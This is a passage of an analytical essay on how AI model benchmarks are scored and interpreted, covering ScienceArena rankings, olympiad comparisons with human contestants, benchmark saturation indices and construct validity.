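The choice of exams can affect a ranking more than the rule for combining them. For ScienceArena, Zhao and colleagues convert each model's exam marks to percentages and average the thirteen exams with equal weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first among fourteen models with 88.7%, and GPT-5.5 ranks fifth with 78.8%. On the four exams from 2026 alone, GPT-5.5 ranks first with 93.3%, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 89.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 88.5%, though the margins of error overlap.

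These four exams are also among the thirteen. On the other nine, GPT-5.5 averages about 72% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 89%. Gemini does almost equally well on both groups, while GPT-5.5 does 21 points better on the 2026 exams. Part of the reason may be that Zhao and colleagues gave models that can read images the original figures for the 2026 exams but only text for the rest. Gemini received the figures too, though, so they would explain the difference only if they helped GPT-5.5 much more. The particular exams also matter, since over three-quarters of GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini on the 2026 exams comes from the Nordic-Baltic physics olympiad, where GPT-5.5 earned 59.2 of 72 marks and Gemini earned 48.3.

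Weighting each exam equally also makes physics count seven times as much as biology, because physics has seven exams and biology has one. If each science counted for a third of the score, GPT-5.5 would rise from fifth to fourth, passing Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.7-Max did slightly better in physics and chemistry but got 77% in biology, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5.

*BenchScope* (2026) reports similar effects in a much larger ranking built from six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of 10,000 random sets of weights, and 23 models came first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of sets. Dropping a single benchmark moved the leader to fourth, even though one of the remaining five ranked the models almost identically. The ranking as a whole stayed much the same, with nine of the top ten models still in the top ten. A leaderboard can therefore identify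 strong models without reliably showing which one is strongest.

### What a single number hides

A correct ranking is not enough to support a claim about general ability, because a model can have a high average and still be very weak in one subject. A model that scores 100% in six subjects and zero in the seventh averages 86%, which beats a model that scores 80% in all seven. The medal table can rank a model first despite weaknesses in even more subjects. In June 2024, a model would have won four golds and first place with 29% in mathematics, 32% in physics, 45% in astronomy, 9% in computing and zero in the other three subjects, an average of 16%.

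*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that make it harder for strengths to offset weaknesses. They belong to one family. For $n$ subject scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The limit at $p=0$ is the geometric mean, $p=-1$ gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without end the result approaches the lowest score. Applied to the seven OlympicArena subjects, the formula gives:

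| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3 | 33.2 | 26.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.4 | 30.4 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.6 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4V | 31.7 | 27.0 | 21.0 | 6.9 |

GPT-4V ranks last on the ordinary average but second on the harmonic mean, and Claude has the lowest minimum score. Both changes come from the computing scores. But a computing score of 5% partly reflects the rule that a program must pass every test on a single attempt, so the harmonic mean and the minimum depend even more than the ordinary average on whether percentages in different subjects are comparable. They are useful for flagging a gap in a model's abilities, but less useful for deciding which of two models is more general.

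Like the overall score, a subject score can hide large differences in performance between topics. Zhao and colleagues found that the fourteen models in ScienceArena together earned 78% of the available marks in physical chemistry but 35% in stereochemistry, the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space.

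## How models compare with human contestants

Olympiads publish their contestants' marks, so researchers can compare a model's score with those of the students who sat the same exam. A medal-equivalent score is one that would have met the contest's medal cutoff. By late 2026 the best AI systems had gold-equivalent scores in mathematics, programming, physics, chemistry and biology. In all of these except chemistry, at least one system had also equalled or beaten the top student. But some of these tests were much more like a real contest than others.

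### Physics, chemistry and biology

In ScienceArena, Zhao and colleagues compared fourteen models with students on three international exams. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, had the highest score on all three.

| Exam | Maximum | Gold cutoff | Best student | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Models at gold level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 | 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 | 6 of 14 |
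| Chemistry 2025 | 60 | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 | 8 of 14 |
| Biology 2023 | 453 | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 | 8 of 14 |

All three exams were public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so its training data may have included them. Zhao and colleagues graded the answers with model judges in physics and chemistry and with the official answer key in biology, instead of using the olympiads' own markers.

The model's lead over the best physics student is a quarter of a mark, too small to mean much. The judges' totals could differ from those of human medallists by up to a point, and a model's score changes from run to run. In the same team's comparison of ways to present the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.30 on the 2025 physics exam with the method behind the table, about two marks below its score in the table. Both scores are well above the gold cutoff, but the lower one is below the best student's.

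In chemistry, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12 marks above the gold cutoff and 8 below the best student. The weakest of the fourteen models, MiniMax M2.7, would have narrowly missed a bronze.

In biology, seven models beat the top student, while the six that can't read images all fell short of gold. The reason isn't obvious, because Zhao and colleagues gave every model this exam as text, and some of the six did better than GPT-5.5 on the 2025 physics exam. Older models had already done well in biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, scored 404, and GPT-5 scored 395, less than half a mark behind the winner.

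### The mathematics olympiad

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then computed for two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later, a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. It solved five of the six problems completely and earned 35 points, a gold-medal score. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its own models, while five students at that year's contest earned full marks.

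IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria they use for students' work. OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its proofs independently, according to BGNES's *Humans beat AI in prestigious math competition*. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. Luong and Lockhart also note that the IMO checked the answers, not the system or process that produced them.

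One coordinator was sceptical even of the grading. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. When coordinators grade students' work, they use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult each other to keep the marks consistent.

The difference matters most for flawed or incomplete proofs, where graders have to decide how many points to deduct for a gap. A clean, complete proof is much easier to mark. Both companies published their proofs, and a reader in the same online discussion who checked the answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks on all three. The 35 points are therefore probably about right.

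The coordinator's other complaint, about selective reporting, is harder to answer. The IMO publishes every student's mark, even a zero, but a company whose model does badly can choose not to publish the result. The public therefore hears about the successes without knowing how many models were tested.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) each announced a perfect score of 42 on the IMO problems. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report published by GMA News, says that companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 中华网, reports that Huawei took part at the IMO's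 invitation and quotes Dolinar confirming its 42 points.

Only seven of the 666 students at IMO 2026 had full marks. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the cutoff for gold as 29 and lists the UK team's marks for each problem. All six UK students fully solved problems 1 and 4, but only one solved problem 3, and only that student solved problem 6. Another won gold with 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on problem 6. A strong student may have to solve the two hardest problems to get from gold to a perfect score, so "gold-medal level" is a poor description of what the best systems did in 2026.

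Huawei and Xiaohongshu entered very different systems. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry as an agent optimised for competitions. It could check intermediate results, go back when a line of reasoning failed, and use outside tools for algebra and geometry. Xiaohongshu entered a language model, dots-note-3.0. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that it is the lightest of the three models in its family, so Xiaohongshu did not need its largest model to achieve its score.

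Deedy Das, a partner at an investment firm, gave the 2026 problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each. This is weaker evidence than marks from the IMO, because Das ran the test independently of the organisers and AFP does not report who marked the proofs. If the marks are roughly right, models from several companies could already get full marks or close to it.

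### Programming contests

The strongest result against human contestants is in programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The best student scored 498.27, and the cutoff for gold was 361.12. The developers ran the system during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Ginsburg believes it is the first AI system to beat the top contestant on a set of problems from this olympiad.

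The result owes much to what the developers built around the model. They collected 22,000 programming problems and used them for further training. They also developed GenCorrect, a procedure that generates a range of solutions, evaluates them and uses the feedback to write better ones. Ginsburg gives separate figures for a smaller model on the 2025 contest, where gold required 438.3 points:

| Version of the smaller model | Score in 2025 |
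|---|---|
| before the extra training | 130 |
| after the extra training | 291 |
| after the extra training, with GenCorrect | 468 |

GenCorrect added 177 points, slightly more than the training did. Without it, the trained model would have scored far below the gold cutoff. The medal-equivalent score therefore measures the model and the search procedure together, and the same model would do much worse if asked for a single program.

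At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025).

### A physics test on which students did better

PhysElite, the collection of physics problems from students' study materials, is a counterexample. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models on it, and the best, Grok-4.2, got 33.7% of the answers right. Fifteen prize-winning secondary-school students averaged 48.5%. The students' lead was largest in optics, where they scored 57.3% and Grok-4.2 scored 25.4%. (The overall figures are rough. The paper's subject scores and problem counts imply about 32% for Grok-4.2.)

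The comparison favours the students because the problems came from the training materials of fifteen prize-winners, and the human scores came from the students' usual training records. The students may have practised many of the same or similar problems, which olympiads try to prevent by setting new ones.

Familiarity may not explain why the models did so badly, though. Gemini 3 Pro got only 21.8% on PhysElite, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to full marks on an international olympiad paper. Difficulty alone can't explain the low score, since 32% of PhysElite's problems are rated in the easy range. Strict marking may explain it, because about two-thirds of the answers are formulas, which a solver can write in many equivalent ways. But when Xu and colleagues also scored the steps of each solution, the students still led the best model by 65.2 to 49.6. Mistakes in the scanned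 problems could have hurt the models more than students who had their own copies, but the paper gives no direct evidence of this. Until someone explains the gap, PhysElite is weak evidence that students are still ahead on new problems, and better evidence that a human baseline depends on which problems the humans have practised.

### What a medal-equivalent score leaves out

The physics and chemistry scores leave out laboratory work, which accounts for 20 of the 50 marks in physics. A system that scored 29.45 in theory and nothing in the laboratory would lose to a student who scored 23.4 in theory and earned 6.1 of the 20 laboratory marks. Zhao and colleagues avoid an unfair comparison by using students' theory scores as the cutoffs, so their "gold" is for theory alone, and the olympiads award no such medal. ScienceArena doesn't test whether a robot could do well in the experimental exam.

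Some medal-equivalents are based on another year's cutoffs. For the 2026 chemistry exam, Zhao and colleagues used the 2025 cutoffs. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a high 54.91 out of 60 on that exam, but this doesn't show where it would have placed among the students who took it. Cutoffs can change a lot between years. In the informatics olympiad, the gold cutoff fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have earned gold only in 2026.

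Time limits restrict computers less than people, because a computer can run many attempts at once. Google's 2025 system used what the company calls parallel thinking to explore and combine several possible solutions simultaneously. Suppose a system has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem in a single attempt and can reliably recognise a correct proof. If it makes 20 independent attempts at the same time, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. If each attempt takes 4.5 hours, the system meets the students' time limit but does 90 hours of work in total.

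Whether it is unfair for a model to make many attempts in parallel depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Parallel attempts are a real advantage and should count in a measure of what AI can do. However, they make it harder to tell whether a model reasons as well as a student, because the score reflects both the quality of each attempt and the number of attempts. The advantage also depends on the system recognising a correct proof, which is harder than testing a program.

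Models may also get help that students don't. Luong and Lockhart report that Google gave Gemini access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Huawei's agent could use algebra software, while students have pens, rulers and compasses. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes the companies' 2025 tests as "a computerized approximation of the exam". General hints are probably a small advantage, since students get similar advice from coaches over years of training. A hint about a particular problem would matter much more, and outsiders can't rule one out without seeing the full instructions.

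The way testers present the exam can decide who gets a medal. Students receive the whole paper at once, while ScienceArena's main results come from models that answered one part of a problem at a time, which tends to raise their scores. These are the 2025 physics scores of the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested both ways, on an exam where gold required 23.4 marks:

| Model | Whole problem at once | One part at a time |
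|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19 | 27.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84 | 25.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80 | 25.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90 | 22.73 |

One model reached gold with the first method and three with the second. GPT-5.5 also answered one part at a time in the main results, but it scored only 22.08 there and dropped to silver. A medal-equivalent near the cutoff can therefore depend on chance in a single run. Students who run out of time don't get another try, but ScienceArena retried a question up to five times if a model gave an empty or incomplete answer, for example because it had used up its reasoning limit.

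The cost of the mathematics results is unclear. The IMO could not verify how much computing power the companies used in 2025, and a score that cost millions of dollars would matter less in practice than one that cost ten dollars. Results in programming suggest that the cost can be low, since the best models on Vals AI's leaderboard cost a few dollars per test to run.

Most of the humans in these comparisons are still at school. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) gives the ages of the two American students with perfect scores as 16 and 18. No olympiad has a cutoff for working scientists, so a gold-equivalent score doesn't show how a model compares with them. Many scientists would probably do worse than a medallist on these exams, because medallists have trained for this kind of problem and scientists mostly haven't. But scientists spend their time on things the exams don't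 include. The mathematics professor who wrote the Scientific American article once sat the selection exam for the US team and didn't win a place. Beating every student at contest problems is a much narrower achievement than surpassing the best scientists in their own fields.

### Where models still lose marks

Zhao and colleagues sorted the exam questions by topic and calculated the share of available marks that the fourteen models together earned on each topic. The best models score above these averages, but the averages show which topics are hardest for the models overall.

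| Science | Weakest topics | Strongest topic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | stereochemistry 34.7%, inorganic and coordination chemistry 56.8% | spectroscopy and other analysis 86.6% |
| Biology | experimental data 64.3%, bioinformatics and statistics 76.6% | biochemistry 91.4% |
| Physics | thermodynamics 74.1%, astrophysics 76.8% | modern and atomic physics 83.7% |

One problem in the 2025 chemistry olympiad illustrates the low score in stereochemistry. It asks for a step called an Evans aldol reaction. An aldol reaction joins two molecules with a new bond between carbon atoms. One of the molecules first becomes an enolate, a more reactive form. In the Evans version, the enolate carries a bulky group, called an auxiliary, that shields one side, so the other molecule tends to attach from the opposite side.

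Contestants had to predict the product with the Zimmerman–Traxler model, which treats the reacting atoms as a six-membered ring, usually shaped like a chair. A solver needs to do four things:

1. Identify the groups attached to the enolate in the question.
2. Put each group in the correct position on the ring.
3. Work out from the ring which way the groups point in the product.
4. Draw the product with the auxiliary still attached.

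Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the reaction and explained it fluently, but it went wrong at the first step by using a generic textbook enolate instead of the one in the question. It then put groups in the wrong positions. The judge gave it 0 of 15 points for the ring and 0 of 4 for the product. This kind of reaction typically creates two carbon atoms whose groups can each be arranged in two ways, so there are four possible products with the same atoms and bonds. Recalling the reaction's name and general course is not enough to determine which of the four is the required answer.

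Part of the weakness in stereochemistry may come from the format. Students draw molecules, but in ScienceArena models have to describe them in writing, so a model might know the right structure and lose marks by describing it badly. The medallists' notes suggest that models also misunderstand some of the chemistry. On another question in the same exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested the formula might contain a misprint, built its answer on an incorrect carbon skeleton, and got no marks.

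The biology figure of 64.3% for experimental data is much less reliable than it looks. It comes from only 14 graded answers (9 of 14 correct is 64.3%), and there were 14 models, so it almost certainly reflects a single question.

Individual questions are better evidence that models have trouble with experiments. One question describes what happens to *Symbiodinium*, a type of alga, when researchers remove different nutrients, and models must judge whether each of five statements is true. Six strong models averaged 2.83 out of 5. At one point per statement, that is 17 correct answers out of 30, and guessing would give about 15. The models often identified changes in how fast the algae multiplied, but were wrong about which nutrients changed the proportion of algae at each life stage.

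In another question, models had to match four experimental designs to four hypotheses about how guppies choose mates. Several strong models got the first two right but swapped the other two, confusing a control for the males' activity with a control for a general preference for one side or group. Both questions require the solver to track what each part of an experiment tests, and neither depends on obscure facts.

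In physics, a wrong assumption early in a problem often spoils the later parts. On a 2025 olympiad problem about a mechanical system whose components affect each other, GPT-5 wrote detailed equations but missed a constraint on the total force, and the medallists gave it 0 out of 1 on two parts. Its later equations followed from each other but described the wrong situation. Asking for one part at a time did not prevent such errors, because a model that started with the wrong picture of the system tended to keep it.

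Other physics errors were smaller. In a different problem from the same exam, GPT-5 got the theory right and used the right curve on a graph, but read off the wrong point. The medallists gave it 0.3 out of 0.5 marks.

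## How fast benchmarks reach their ceiling

Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models on the theory exam of the 2026 physics olympiad, and six of them scored 29.75 out of 30. The other eight scored between 20.75 and 28, so the exam still separated strong models from weaker ones, but it could not be used to rank the top six. A model far better at physics than those six could have scored only 0.25 points higher.

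The speed at which benchmarks reach their ceiling is a problem for anyone who treats rising scores as a sign of progress toward superintelligence. Once the best models get nearly full marks, next year's models probably will too. That result is about equally likely whether or not AI is approaching superintelligence, so it is hardly evidence either way.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are so close that the differences could be chance, and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but not near that ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. One example is LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions. In the paper's data, LiveBench's top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other,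 but at about 79%. About a fifth of the test was still unsolved, so a new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

This definition doesn't depend on human performance. People with or pursuing a PhD got 65% on GPQA, and models could all score above that and still differ by 20 points. In ScienceArena's biology exam, the seven models that beat the best student scored from 407 to 431 out of 453, so the exam still distinguished some of them. A benchmark can also saturate below human level, for instance if errors in the answer key keep every model at 80%.

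### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculate how large the gap between the first and fifth models is relative to the error in measuring it. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two models' accuracies and $n$ is the number of questions, then

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}} \qquad\qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The denominator of the first fraction is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The index $S$ is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. At $S = 0.7$, the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors.

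In June 2024, the published scores of the first and fifth models on OlympicArena were 40.47% and 25.53%, on 9,977 problems. The standard error is about 0.066, so $R$ is 0.149 divided by 0.066, or about 2.27, and $S$ is about 0.006. The benchmark was nowhere near saturation. (The fifth score was probably a mistake. With 24.36%, the score of the next model down, $S$ would be about 0.002.)

Here is how that compares with some of the benchmarks in the study. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The GPQA Diamond row applies the formula to the five scores that Akhtar and colleagues list and to the benchmark's 198 questions. (They give the number of questions as 564, which would make $S$ 0.80.)

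| Benchmark | Questions | Top score | Gap, first to fifth | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | about 79% | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 87.7% | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | not listed | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| OlympicArena, June 2024 | 9,977 | 40.5% | 14.9 | 2.27 | 0.006 |

LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, although models had almost no room left to improve on MATH-500. The index covers only the first of the two conditions, how close the models' scores are to each other. A high index can therefore mean saturation or stagnation, and readers have to check the scores to tell which.

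The square root of $n$ is also unusual. The ordinary formula for the error of a percentage divides by $n$ itself, but here OlympicArena's 9,977 problems count as only 100. Akhtar and colleagues wanted to prevent a few enormous benchmarks from getting very low values because of their size. The resulting standard error is much too large for judging whether one model is better than another, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for comparing models. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the 11.4-point gap is 1.23 of these standard errors but nearly 9 ordinary ones.

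Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0 or 1 left the order of the benchmarks similar, with correlations of about 0.9, but fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The number of benchmarks counted as saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of exponent.

For the 2026 physics exam, the gap between first and fifth is zero, so $S$ is 1 whatever the standard error. Without an exact tie, the formula would be unsuitable because it is meant for accuracy averaged over many separate questions. The exam has three long problems with partial credit and parts that build on each other, so its thirty marks can't be treated as thirty independent questions. For other kinds of scores, Akhtar and colleagues recommend estimating the error another way, such as from repeated runs.

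In Zhao and colleagues' repeat runs of this exam, GPT-5.5 got the same score every time, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores spread over two marks and averaged 28.75. Gemini's place in the tie was probably the result of a good run.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the 2025 AIME. They took most of their candidate benchmarks from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 for which it was very high.

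Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is weak and not statistically significant on its own, but age remained a predictor in a regression that included the other factors. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising their models against the same test until the scores converge, though they say their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation could be that people designed benchmarks in 2019 for much weaker models. The 43% figure is more striking as a measure of speed, because it means that many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years.

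The finding about size follows partly from how the index is calculated. Larger benchmarks have a smaller standard error, which raises $R$ and lowers $S$ even if the models' scores are identical. If GPQA Diamond had 10,000 questions and the same five scores, its index would be 0.40 instead of 0.88. Larger benchmarks are better at distinguishing models with close scores, but the finding is not evidence that models take longer to master them.

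New olympiad exams protect best against leaked problems, but each has few problems, which makes scores less precise. The *AI model leaderboard* from There's AI For That already lists GPT-5.2 at 100% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Combining many exams, as ScienceArena does, makes scores somewhat more precise.

The study found no sign that private test sets protect a benchmark from saturation, and its abstract presents this as a general result. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the researchers could have missed even a large effect, and the finding is weak evidence against keeping questions secret. The evidence on answer formats is stronger. The sample had 28 benchmarks with closed formats such as multiple choice and 31 with open-ended answers, and the two groups were of similar ages and saturated to about the same extent.

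Benchmarks written by experts took longer to reach their ceiling than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. That is mildly encouraging for olympiad-based tests, since experts set the problems. But experts also wrote GPQA, and within two years it had lost most of its value for ranking the best models.

### Three score histories

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out in November 2023. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 92.4%, according to There's An AI For That. A CodingFleet review, which relies on developers' own figures, lists four models from 2026 that scored between 91.3% and 94.5%. The test has 198 questions, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by about six questions.

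When gaps are this small, a scoring rule can matter more than any difference in knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions that its safeguards flag as risky, and testers can send those questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The lower score describes what a user without the fallback would get, but it is a badly misleading measure of what the model knows about science.

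Humanity's Last Exam started much lower, partly because its organisers had removed questions that models could answer. At its launch in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. A few weeks later, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported the result of an OpenAI agent that can search the web, and suggested that AI might already have come over 25% of the way towards exceeding what humans know. This treats the score as the share of a distance covered, so about two-thirds of that progress would have come in the few weeks after the launch, largely because OpenAI had released a different kind of system.

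Scores have kept rising since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives each model one attempt at the 2,158 questions without images. In the company's *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 55.5%. In a newer edition, *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%.

The exam has less room for improvement than it appears to, because many of its official answers are wrong. If 20% of the official answers were wrong and models never matched them, a score of 61.4% would mean that Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 77% of the questions with correct official answers. At 30%, it would have solved 88%. The true ceiling is uncertain, so nobody can say exactly how close the best models are to it.

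Small improvements on this exam are hard to interpret too. The software company Vellum, using Anthropic's figures, lists Claude Fable 5 at 57.8%, while *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports 53%, with refusals on 9% of the questions. The gap between those scores is larger than the roughly three-point gain Anthropic measured from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Tools also reduce the differences between models. Three recent Anthropic models were 4.3 points apart without tools and only 1.4 points apart with them.

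Testers have begun to move away from some benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy evaluations". The company's overall index instead uses a version of the exam called HLE-Diamond.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, rose faster than even optimists expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd had been more bullish than most and had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. A FrontierMath percentage means little without the difficulty level, because scores can differ widely between levels. GPT-5.5 Pro's published score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was 39.6% according to CodingFleet.

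### Why a score slows down near the top

A percentage is a poor scale for the speed of progress. Suppose that each new generation of models triples the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for every wrong one:

| Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | |
| 3 | 75% | 25 points |
| 9 | 90% | 15 |
| 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 81 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

Measured by the odds of a correct answer, every generation improves equally, but a plot of the scores would show progress almost stopping near the ceiling. Scores also understate improvement near the bottom of the scale, where going from 1% to 3% improves the odds about as much as going from 50% to 75%.

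GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA Diamond, or 0.64 right answers for every wrong one. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4%, or about 12 right answers for every wrong one, a ratio 19 times as high. Another 19-fold increase would raise the score to 99.6%, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 53 for the first. This ratio is also an imperfect measure of ability, because GPQA has four options per question, so some of GPT-4's right answers were guesses, and a few errors in the answer key would stop any model from reaching 99.6%. But the example shows that a flattening curve near the top of a benchmark is not evidence that AI progress is slowing. Similarly, a steep rise through the middle may reflect many questions of similar difficulty, which models become able to solve at about the same time.

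### Mastery or lost resolution

When the best models all get nearly full marks, they may have mastered the task, or the test may be too blunt to detect the differences that remain. Akhtar and colleagues regard mastery as real progress and a blunt test as a reason to revise the benchmark. Researchers need evidence beyond the scores to tell which it is.

The top model on MATH-500 got four questions wrong (99.2%), and the fifth-ranked model got nine wrong (98.2%). If all five models gave the same "wrong" answer to a question, the answer key would be the first thing to check, and the scores might understate the models' ability. Errors that change from run to run look more like slips. A cluster of errors in one topic, such as geometry, would be evidence against mastery even if the average score were high.

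SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, failed a check of this kind. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's reasons for no longer using it. Many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working programs, and high scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. The benchmark's plateau was therefore weak evidence of the limits of AI programming.

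Researchers can also test for consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

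Most of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If errors are independent, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four answers in a row right 85% of the time, and a model that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. So the lower scores don't necessarily reveal a weakness that single attempts had hidden. The stricter rule is useful because it spreads out the high scores, widening a two-point range to twelve points. Better evidence against mastery is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

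Token use can also separate models that have the same score. Of the two models with perfect scores on Vals AI's programming leaderboard, one used about eight times as many tokens as the other.

The most direct check is a harder exam in the same subject. Zhao and colleagues gave the six models tied at 29.75 the 2026 Nordic-Baltic physics olympiad, under the same protocol. The models scored between 46.8 and 59.2 out of 72, or 65% to 82%. Some of that 17-percentage-point spread will be due to chance, but when the team repeated the 2026 international physics and chemistry exams, no model's scores varied by more than about 8% of the marks. So the six models were probably not equally good at physics. None had mastered olympiad physics, since even the top scorer, GPT-5.5, lost nearly 13 marks.

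## What ability the scores measure

A model that scores 90% on an olympiad exam is good at that exam, but people who quote the score usually want to claim more, for instance that the model is good at scientific reasoning. Researchers can't measure scientific reasoning directly, so they infer it from answers to test questions. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have the same problem measuring personality and intelligence.

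### Four kinds of validity

A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. OlympicArena's content validity looks weak. Huang and colleagues set out to test reasoning from incomplete and inconsistent knowledge, but olympiad organisers try hard to make their problems complete and consistent. A model could solve such problems well and still reason badly from two sets of measurements that contradict each other.

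Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, tested models of similar size on two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems, one that asks only for final answers and one that asks for complete proofs. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the team's own SU-01 scored 78.0% and 77.5% on final answers, but 23.1% and 57.6% on proofs. If both tests measured a single mathematical ability, two models that scored about the same on one should have had similar scores on the other.

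A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't mainly reflect something other than the ability it is meant to measure. A physics score should depend much more on physics than on how well a model reads the labels in a diagram. Huang and colleagues had people examine 16 of GPT-4V's wrong answers in each OlympicArena subject to find out why it failed. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause, but many errors came from missing knowledge or misreading the question. A low score on the benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a model reasons poorly.

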